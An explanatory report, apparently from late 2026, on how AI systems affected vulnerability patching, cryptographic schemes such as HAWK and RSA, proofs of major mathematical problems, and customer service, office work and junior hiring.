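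Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated, but the number would also be low if defenders had found the flaws in time. He accepts that AI is effective at finding flaws, and the results at Mozilla and Cloudflare are good evidence for this. His figures are better evidence of how little of this work has so far reached the people who use open-source software.

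### Patches and the November outages

Finding flaws used to be the slow step, because few people had the skill. The slow step is now the work that follows, most of which people still do. Someone has to check that the flaw is real and new, report it to the maintainer, and fix the code without breaking anything else. Then everyone who runs the program has to install the fix. In the eight weeks before 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 candidate flaws and learned of 208 new patches, or about 57 candidates for each patch.

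Many Glasswing partners have the model write patches as well as find flaws, though Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is still not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. Installing patches is harder to speed up. A hospital or bank may need to test a new version against dozens of other programs to make sure nothing breaks, and it often has to stop a system to replace it. Delay has also become more dangerous, because hackers now use AI to study published patches and work out which flaws they close. Those flaws stay open on systems that haven't been updated.

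A run of outages in November 2026 made many people suspect that this was already happening on a large scale. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) cites an analysis by the researcher Rohit Krishnan, who found the run probably the worst since August 2013. The official explanations mostly point elsewhere:

- **Microsoft** said that a bug it had introduced in July disabled more than 80% of the servers that handle connections to Microsoft 365, its email and office service, from 12 November. The bug was in a network fix, whose purpose Microsoft did not give. It said that AI was not the cause.
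- **The Federal Aviation Administration** stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November, after a router replacement. It was the longest nationwide stop in 25 years.
- **JPMorgan Chase** blamed a software bug for delayed payments on 16 November.
- **Apple** blamed an internal update for the failure of several of its services on 17 November.
- **The National Security Agency (NSA)**, the American signals intelligence agency, lost an internal network for classified messages on the same day, "during scheduled routine maintenance".

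PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* treats the first three outages as unrelated, and the government said there was no indication of a link or an attack. Officials have connected only the NSA's outage to AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and an urgent call for updates followed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching, and that this had happened at the NSA.

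One confirmed case out of five or more is weak evidence that AI-driven patching caused the week's disruptions, but it does show that fixing flaws can break the system being protected. Senator Mark Warner, who co-chairs the Senate's cybersecurity group, went further and said there was good reason to believe that the disruptions were side effects of efforts to make systems safer. The stated causes at the FAA and JPMorgan Chase don't obviously fit that description.

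### Weaknesses in ciphers

Project Glasswing mostly looked for mistakes in how programmers had written their software, but the mathematics that software relies on can also be flawed. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and a digital signature scheme lets a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. If the mathematical design of either is weak, a program that uses it is unsafe even if its code has no bugs.

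Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says an international team, including the university's own researchers, developed HAWK. The scheme had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of use to find, work out and verify the attack. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

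The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key size. Cryptographers express the strength of a key as the number of steps an attacker would need to break it, usually as a power of two. For a small version of HAWK, the estimated number fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million (2^26). The larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of HAWK's appeal, which came partly from its small keys.

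HAWK's designers withdrew it. Wetmore (2026), writing for the security company Entrust in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, calls this encouraging because the evaluation worked as intended. No product used HAWK yet, so nothing needed patching. In an earlier contest for the same kind of standard, researchers had broken another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. These contests are meant to find such weaknesses early, and AI made the search easier.

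The second result in the same publication was much harder to check. It concerns a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which cryptographers study to judge the full version. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on the weakened version 200 to 800 times faster, though still far too slow to use. At first the model responded that nothing was left to find, and the researcher mainly contributed by sending a handful of messages urging it to keep looking for new ideas. It found the improvement in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The team could check the HAWK attack by running it from start to finish, but the AES attack is too slow to run, so people had to follow the argument by hand.

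Google DeepMind used its agents in a similar way on RSA, an older system for encryption and signatures. The Russian-language news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) describes two results from November that the agents obtained under specialist supervision, with researchers from the University of California, San Diego and the French institute Inria. Both concern 1024-bit keys, which are now obsolete. One result undermines an older method of protecting signatures and improves on the best previous attack by a factor of 1,600. The other reduces the average work needed to break each further key by a factor of 30 when an attacker works on many at once. Neither result affects keys of 2048 bits or more, which banks and messaging services use.

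HAWK was not yet in use and 1024-bit RSA keys were already being phased out, so publishing these results put few people at risk, which is probably part of why they are public. A weakness in a widely used cipher would be more important, but its discoverers would have good reason to keep it secret, so the published cases may understate what these models can do.

Events in late November and early December support this suspicion. Over the last weekend of November, rumours spread that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* found no sign that this was true. But on 30 November Anthropic announced a result that lowered its long-term confidence in two of the new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers, though the result posed no practical threat for now. Two days later the NSA told operators of national security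 systems to strengthen their encryption, citing, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some ciphers now in use. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed on something important and could not yet give all the details. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA and two other American agencies also issued a joint assessment that AI's progress had not yet put encryption at risk on a wide scale.

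Replacing a cipher takes far longer than patching a program, because every device and service that exchanges messages has to change. Officials in the United States and elsewhere want the move to quantum-resistant encryption finished by 2031. The NSA advises its users to isolate and monitor any system they can't upgrade immediately. Many of the replacements rely on the same family of mathematical problems, known as lattice problems. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, warned that there would be "no obvious replacement" if those proved insecure.

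## Proving mathematical theorems

Unlike the attack on HAWK, most of the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 had no practical purpose, and hardly anyone would have paid for it, yet few fields changed so quickly. In February a challenge called First Proof gave entrants one week to have AI models answer ten research-level questions. Mathematicians had picked questions that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The models solved more than half of them, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. After that, barely a day went by without similar news, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.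 By December, AI had helped settle two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000.

### Why mathematics came so early

A mathematician can usually state an open problem in a page or less, and the statement is public, so an agent can start on it without a customer's files, a security clearance or a laboratory. The output is also checkable, as in programming.

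Frequent failure is also less of a problem in mathematics than in most fields, because one correct proof is enough. Suppose a system proves a theorem in 1% of its attempts and a computer can tell which attempts are right. Then 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one proof (1 − 0.99^300). Repeated attempts help less than this in practice, since copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places, but a developer can still discard many failures.

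In the autumn, OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model, and on 6 October it published solutions to at least 372 of them, or about 9%. Each solution took, on average, computing power equal to about three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that most of the solutions came from a single prompt. A 9% success rate would be too low for office work, where somebody needs each particular task done, but in mathematics OpenAI could publish the successes and leave out the rest. It has released no data on which problems the model failed to solve.

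### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which is slow and requires a willing expert. *Historias de la IA* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) compares the computer's new role to that of Nick Katz, the colleague who helped Andrew Wiles check his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s.

Lean, a programming language and proof checker, now does most of this checking. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author first defines a number n as even if some whole number k makes n = 2k. The proof takes two even numbers, 2k and 2m, gives k + m as the whole number the definition requires, and cites the rule that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). Lean's core, called the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or a few basic axioms. If the author gives k + m + 1 instead, the kernel rejects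 the proof and Lean returns an error message.

An agent can use these messages as a coding agent uses failed tests. The check is stricter than a software test, which tries only particular inputs, because a Lean proof covers every case of the theorem.

In a typical large effort, many agents look for an argument in ordinary mathematical language, and once they find one, agents translate it into Lean. The translation can take a lot of work. In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude write a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took about 11 days and came to 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines. Nobody will read all of it, so confidence in the proof depends on Lean's kernel, two independent checking programs and people reading the statement of the final theorem.

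Only 127 of the 372 solutions that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. The release had 722 papers, and OpenAI soon withdrew three, none of which had Lean proofs. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, so mathematicians will probably need years to read the unchecked ones.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air, water and blood move. For a fluid of constant density they are

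∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. The Millennium problem is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether the speed at some point can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Viscosity works against a blowup by smoothing out the motion.

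The Clay Institute listed four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would settle the problem. A and B are versions of the claim that flows stay smooth. C and D are versions of the claim that flows can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's system proved C and D.

The force f makes the problem easier, because one can pick a velocity that blows up, put it into the equation and solve for the f that balances it. But normally f blows up too, which the problem doesn't allow. The agents found a vortex that spirals inward while it gets longer and thinner. Its huge terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity cancel almost exactly, leaving a smooth f. The energy stays finite because the fast central region shrinks as it speeds up.

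OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, the company set agents to work on all the open ones and a few easier questions. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and each group could exchange messages. Different groups got different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite.

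One of the easier questions concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup in the Euler equations, with no outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group ran roughly 10,000 agents at once and finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker public model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. People chose the target and redirected the effort, and the agents found the argument.

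OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that OpenAI representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. Willison reached the same figure by applying GPT-6 Astra's public price to the 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote on all the problems they tried. The 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million at that price. Both sums are several times the $1 million prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

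### The dispute over credit

The rumours that prompted OpenAI's effort were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic. They had used a smooth outside force to prove blowup for three sets of equations, the last being the three-dimensional Euler equations. Buckmaster published this work on the day of OpenAI's announcement and apologised that the papers were unfinished. According to Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, he said that OpenAI only took up the problem after hearing of his work, pressed him to accept publication arrangements he didn't want, and twice asked him to drop Alpöge as co-author. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

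Buckmaster had used OpenAI's tools in his research, so the more serious question is whether his unpublished ideas reached the model. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. The two sides' proofs differ a great deal, which favours OpenAI's account. But both sides agree that the rumour started the effort, and even a rumour of success is valuable, because a company with plenty of computing power can learn from it which problem is within reach.

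Most specialists care more about the case where no outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not cover that case, though the company's agents had settled it for the Euler equations.

### The invariant subspace problem

On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that settled a question about infinite-dimensional spaces. An operator here is a rule that moves every point of a space and respects addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a smaller flat part of the space, such as a line or plane through the origin, that the operator maps into itself. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every operator has a direction in which it only multiplies points by a number, and the line in that direction is invariant. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*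 (2026) calls this fact one of the basic tools of linear algebra, because it lets mathematicians break an operator into simpler pieces.

The open question was whether the same holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, whose points can be pictured as infinite lists of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. Many operators there clearly have an invariant subspace. For example, the operator that shifts every entry one place along and puts a zero at the front maps every list that begins with zero to another list that begins with zero. Per Enflo and Charles Read had found operators with no invariant subspace decades earlier, but only in Banach spaces, a broader class in which points have lengths but angles may not be defined.

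Claude built an operator on Hilbert space that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) traces the idea to a manuscript that OpenAI had posted on 27 September, which settled a weaker question about subspaces that are invariant under every operator that commutes with a given operator. Claude read the manuscript on 5 November and had a proof by 14 November, working inside Anthropic's Slack assistant. The proof builds the operator as the limit of a sequence of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, with tiny perturbations linking copies of the earlier operators. It then assumes that such a subspace exists and derives a contradiction.

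The Lean version has only 3,640 lines, but a person still has to read the theorem's statement, because Lean cannot check whether it is the famous theorem or an easier one that looks similar. Anthropic's notes on the code warn about this. Go Check Yourself read the statement for *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) and found that it concerns Hilbert spaces and adds no convenient assumptions. The auditors also rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three separate kernels, all of which accepted it.

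In one test, the auditors deleted the word "closed" from the Lean statement, and the proof failed, as it should have. The problem asks about closed subspaces, which contain the limit of every converging sequence of their points. Without the word "closed", the problem is easy and has the opposite answer. If you start with any point other than the origin and apply the operator repeatedly, the finite combinations of that point and the results form an invariant subspace that is too small to fill the whole space.

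The result contradicts two 2023 preprints, one of them by Enflo, which concluded that every operator on Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. Both must therefore contain a mistake, which Claude's paper does not point out.

### Counting the solved problems

Between these two results, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude (WFTV, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

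OpenAI's October release alone included 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, by a count that thezvi attributes to Proof of Atlas. The unit distance and invariant subspace results are counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs of general claims, but the Riemann proof establishes a general claim.

A count like this depends on which problems are on the list. A list of famous problems favours those with memorable names or in large fields. Related problems can also be solved together, so 90 entries may represent fewer separate breakthroughs. Some entries may be only partial answers. The October work on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, was a major advance but not a proof.

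The developers aimed at famous problems, so the share of famous problems solved probably exceeds the share of all open problems that AI could solve. OpenAI's 9% success rate on 4,000 problems suggests this, although the company spent little effort on most of them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a different approach, in which an editorial board of mathematicians helps to sort open problems by significance. These judgements are subjective, but they are meant to separate a problem's importance from its fame. Still, 90 of the top 500 problems solved in one release is far too many for the choice of list to explain.

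### Who wanted this

AI companies chose and paid for the most visible of these projects. OpenAI said it published the Navier–Stokes proof to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. An open problem is a good test of that progress because no model can have memorised the answer.

Critics suspect commercial motives. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematics as an unusual form of marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic. *End of Civilization News*, a June 2026 post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, links the publicity to the companies' upcoming share offerings, in which hundreds of billions of dollars depended on whose technology looked better. OpenAI's own account makes the rivalry clear. However, Alpöge announced the Riemann proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, which makes it less likely that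 the announcement was meant to promote the offering.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration against using famous problems as benchmarks. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, reproduces the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. If companies produce answers faster than people can absorb them, a solved problem no longer shows that anybody understands more. The signatories also criticize rushed papers that fail to cite earlier work. More than 8,000 other people had signed the declaration by early October.

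Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that these objections would not hold up over time. He argues that mathematicians have changed their idea of a valid proof before, and that they already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to take in. He adds that a community can work out what an AI's proof means, as it does with difficult human proofs. OpenAI consulted a group of nine mathematicians before the October release and promised to fund conferences on the results. The Association for Human Mathematics was not satisfied. According to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*, it pointed out that the same nine mathematicians had advised companies not to test advanced problems on internal models at all.

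Some mathematicians outside the companies also disagree with the declaration. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects the idea that understanding is its only proper goal. He says many mathematicians, including himself, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. Gowers has had early access to OpenAI's models but has never taken money from the company.

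It matters whether people can learn from the proofs, and so far that has varied widely. Within a week of the unit distance result, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a readable explanation of Claude's invariant subspace proof within days. The Riemann proof, by contrast, consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, trusts the check but says he does not yet understand the proof.

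### What happened to mathematicians

Some mathematicians used these systems in their ordinary research. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London used GPT-5.5 Pro to do routine work in one day that would once have taken him weeks. He compared leading models, in his area, to a solid and tireless PhD student. He thought most mathematicians did not yet realise this was possible, and expected some to adapt soon and others to stay sceptical to the end.

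Models comparable to PhD students are bad news for the students themselves. According to the Fields medallists' declaration, mathematicians often suggest problems to students mainly to develop their skills. A student can still learn from a problem that a model could solve. Gowers tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11, but the attempt later helped him understand some things about sequences much better. It is harder to build a career on such a problem, however, if a model can produce the answer first.

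Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models can now prove theorems without the group's insights, which removes one of the main reasons for its work.

### Little money

Mathematics was among the first fields where general AI systems matched or beat the best experts, and probably the most visible. It was a tiny market. The six Millennium Prizes still on offer at the start of 2026 totaled $6 million, while businesses spent about $4 billion on AI coding tools in 2025. The October results include theoretically faster methods for multiplying matrices, an operation that AI and much other computing depend on, but nobody has yet found a case where they are faster in practice.

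The publicity may have been worth far more to the companies than any of the theorems. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share offering, but there is no way to tell how much of that, if any, was due to mathematics.

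## Customer service and office work

Companies already pay for office work, and forecasts of what AI would take over first have often started there. Customer service looked like the easiest part to automate because it is mostly text or speech, the same questions recur, and companies already record how long each conversation takes and whether the customer has to come back. Other office work looked almost as easy to automate. In a March 2026 paper, Anthropic used an estimate that language models could in principle do 90% of the tasks in office and administrative jobs, close to the 94% for computer and mathematical jobs, though actual use was lower.

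### Call centres

In the best-known early study, the language model assisted customer support workers rather than replacing them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 people who answered technical questions for a software company's business customers. During each conversation, the tool suggested replies that the worker could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had the tool with those still waiting for it. This controlled for events that would have affected both groups, such as a busy month or a faulty product release. However, the company didn't choose the order at random, which makes the design weaker than a fully randomised trial.

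Customer service workers with an AI tool resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The gains went mostly to newer and less skilled workers, whose output rose by about a third, while the best workers gained little. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, also reports that customers were happier and fewer workers quit. The tool probably helped newer and less skilled workers most because it spread the habits of the best ones. A newcomer who had never seen an error message could send roughly the reply an experienced colleague would have written.

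*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a later field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, with less encouraging results. AI help improved the conversations but did not resolve more of the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of the top performers. The American company's customers had long, complicated technical questions, where a good suggestion can decide whether the problem gets solved. But a kinder reply may not solve the problem of a shopper whose parcel never arrived.

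### Companies that replaced support staff

Both studies are about augmentation. Most of the evidence on automation, where the system answers the customer alone, comes from companies' statements about themselves.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also reported that customers finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 before, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that a customer could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant.

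The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course faster. In the summer of 2025 it announced it would cut 45 jobs after putting a voice bot on its phone lines, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The staff union said calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had been wrong to think it no longer needed the jobs, and let the workers stay.

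Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in late summer 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents now handled much of the work. The company said it had moved hundreds of the affected workers to other jobs. Salesforce sells the same agents to its customers, so it has an interest in reporting a large reduction.

The share of conversations a system handles overstates the share of jobs it can do, because it takes the easy conversations first. Suppose two-thirds of a company's chats are simple and take a person five minutes each, and the rest take 20. A system that handles all the simple ones does two-thirds of the chats but saves only a third of the working time. The staff then spend their whole day on the hard cases, and a manager who cut two-thirds of the staff would be short of people.

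### Anthropic's study of its own offices

Anthropic has published a much fuller account of what happens when general AI spreads through all of a company's departments, using itself as the case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, which came out in October 2026, is by Nathan Wilmers of MIT, Regina Catipon of the software company Atlassian, and two of Anthropic's economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. They combined employment records, usage logs, calendars and staff surveys with 17 interviews. Output per employee rose in every department for which Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives figures:

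| Output per employee | May 2026 as a multiple of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Code commits (saved changes) per engineer | 5.1 |
| Data queries per data scientist | 3.1 |
| Contracts per legal employee | 3.1 |
| Deals per salesperson | 1.7 |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 |
| Invoices per accounts-payable employee | 1.4 |

Much of what Anthropic's engineers do is AI research, so the lower rows are a better guide to ordinary offices. The gains in those rows are smaller where the work depends on someone outside the company. A lawyer reviewing standard contracts can go as fast as the reading and drafting allow, but a salesperson has to wait for a customer to agree, and a recruiter has to wait for a candidate to turn up. Even accounts payable staff, whose work looks the most routine of all, have to wait for suppliers to send their invoices.

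AI may not account for all of the increase. Anthropic had tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. When demand for a product is strong, each salesperson closes more deals without working differently. A department that hires more slowly than the company grows will also show higher output per person, whatever tools it uses.

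The study found that in March 2026 Anthropic's agents worked more hours in total than its employees for the first time. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, and 19 times as many in the research departments. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the study counts 40 hours a week for each employee. For agents, it adds up the running time of every agent and every helper agent it starts, leaving out any wait longer than 30 minutes.

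Six times 40 is 240 hours, more than the 168 in a week, so the average employee must have had several agents running at once for much of the time. An agent that splits a search among ten helpers for an hour adds at least ten hours to the total, even if nine of them find nothing. The ratio therefore measures how heavily staff use agents, not how much work agents do in place of people.

### Why human attention became the bottleneck

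In an interactive session, a person gives an instruction, the agent works, and then it waits for the person to respond. This waiting took up about 80% of the time in Anthropic's interactive sessions, so the agent worked for about 12 minutes of an hour-long session. A model that ran twice as fast would shorten that session by only six minutes, and one that finished instantly would still leave 48 minutes of waiting.

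Many employees got around this by running several sessions and answering each as it stopped. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." Running more sessions raises total output until the person has no time left, and after that each new session waits longer for an answer.

Reading takes most of that attention. The study estimated that an engineering or research employee would need 424 hours a week to read everything their interactive sessions produced. The figure was 43 hours in finance and accounting and 35 in sales, roughly a full working week, which would leave no time to act on any of it. Nobody reads it all, so people have to decide what they can safely skip. Engineers can use tests for some of the checking, but lawyers have no such test for a contract, where one altered clause may cost more than the agent saved. This is one reason to expect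 office work to stay closer to augmentation than programming does.

Employees responded by building systems to manage their agents, with standing instructions, progress trackers and automatic reviews. This "meta-work", as it is termed in the study, rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The median employee's meeting time also rose 20% over a year, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, which lists sales calls and interviews among the tasks still done by people.

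Work also moved between departments. One sales representative used an agent to build a dashboard and a deal-tracking system in three to four hours. Previously, an engineer would have built them or, more likely, they would not have been built. Coding sessions among non-technical staff rose 45-fold between August 2025 and May 2026. Agents took over much of the administrative staff's scheduling, email and routine purchase requests, and Anthropic added few administrative staff as it grew.

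### The engineers who adopted agents

Because output per person can rise for many reasons, Wilmers and colleagues also compared individuals. They measured the code produced by 192 engineers before and after they started using coding agents, and by 74 who did not use them over the same period. If both groups had sped up equally, the cause would probably have been company-wide. The adopters' output rose sharply after they started using the agents.

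The comparison accounts for any lasting difference between the groups, such as one having faster programmers, but not for changes that happen just as someone adopts an agent. For example, an engineer who has just taken on an ambitious project has a reason to start using agents and would have written more code anyway. The study notes that adoption was not random. The extra code was no worse by the available measures, since people later deleted or reversed the agents' changes about as often as human ones, but those measures miss much of what makes code good.

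An increase in code also doesn't necessarily bring an equal increase in finished products. Diario TI compares the Anthropic result with *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of more than 500,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. Successive generations of AI tools raised commits (saved changes to code) by 240% in total, projects by 80% and published releases by only 30%. Something similar could easily be true of contracts and deals, though nobody has measured it.

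The study is weak evidence about other firms. Anthropic's staff use a product that their own company makes, and many know its weaknesses better than any customer. The company chose the definitions, two of the four researchers work for it, and the findings came out as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Wilmers and the other researchers acknowledge that one AI laboratory does not represent most companies. The study is more useful as a sign of where difficulties appear once an office has all the AI it wants. At Anthropic, the difficulty was finding time for people to read and make decisions.

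### Fewer juniors

The study also found that between early 2025 and mid-2026, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of all its technical staff. In an April 2026 survey, around a third of machine-learning team managers and a fifth of software team managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

These are shares of a fast-growing workforce. If the company tripled while its technical departments shrank from 61% to 56% of the workforce, the technical staff grew to about 2.75 times its earlier size. Even with the fall in the junior share, the number of junior technical staff grew to about 1.8 times its earlier level. These figures are approximate because the periods don't match exactly, but Anthropic almost certainly employed more junior technical staff in 2026 than in 2025, though it employed far fewer than it would have at the old ratio.

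There is much disagreement, even inside Anthropic, about whether the same thing is happening across the economy. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. McCrory, the company's economist, wrote in July 2026 that he did not yet see a significant impact on the American labour market. Fortune (2026) reported June unemployment of 4.2%, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment.

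### Young workers in American payrolls

A low unemployment rate can hide trouble for a small group, and the best-known evidence of such trouble comes from Stanford University. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, at firms that were in the data throughout the period from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment by age in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

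Little changed for most workers. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower for this age group than if it had kept pace with the rest. The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and then 16%, but they used a different calculation that adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

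A fall in hiring caused the gap. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than others, and both hiring and departures fell across the economy. Base pay hardly moved. The gap appeared in customer support and software development, among other occupations.

The most direct hint that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of whether people mostly automate an occupation's tasks with Claude or collaborate with it on them. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automated use. The effect shrank steadily with age. Collaborative use had no clear relation to young workers' employment and went with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. An ordinary slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern.

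Other findings in the same study count against a simple story:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. When the economists compared jobs with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halved, from 18 to 9 percentage points, and became only marginally significant. Graduates may have been having a bad few years for other reasons. But AI may also be best at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.
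- **The pandemic.** Exposed jobs boomed for young workers in 2020 and had already fallen back to their old position by November 2022. Of the roughly 30-point fall since the peak, 13 points undid the boom, and the other 17 came afterwards.
- **The rest of the country.** In a large government survey, the same gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 points, and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial firms. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed jobs did well in the survey.

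The economists call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Accounting for rising interest rates, a popular rival explanation, does little to close the gap.

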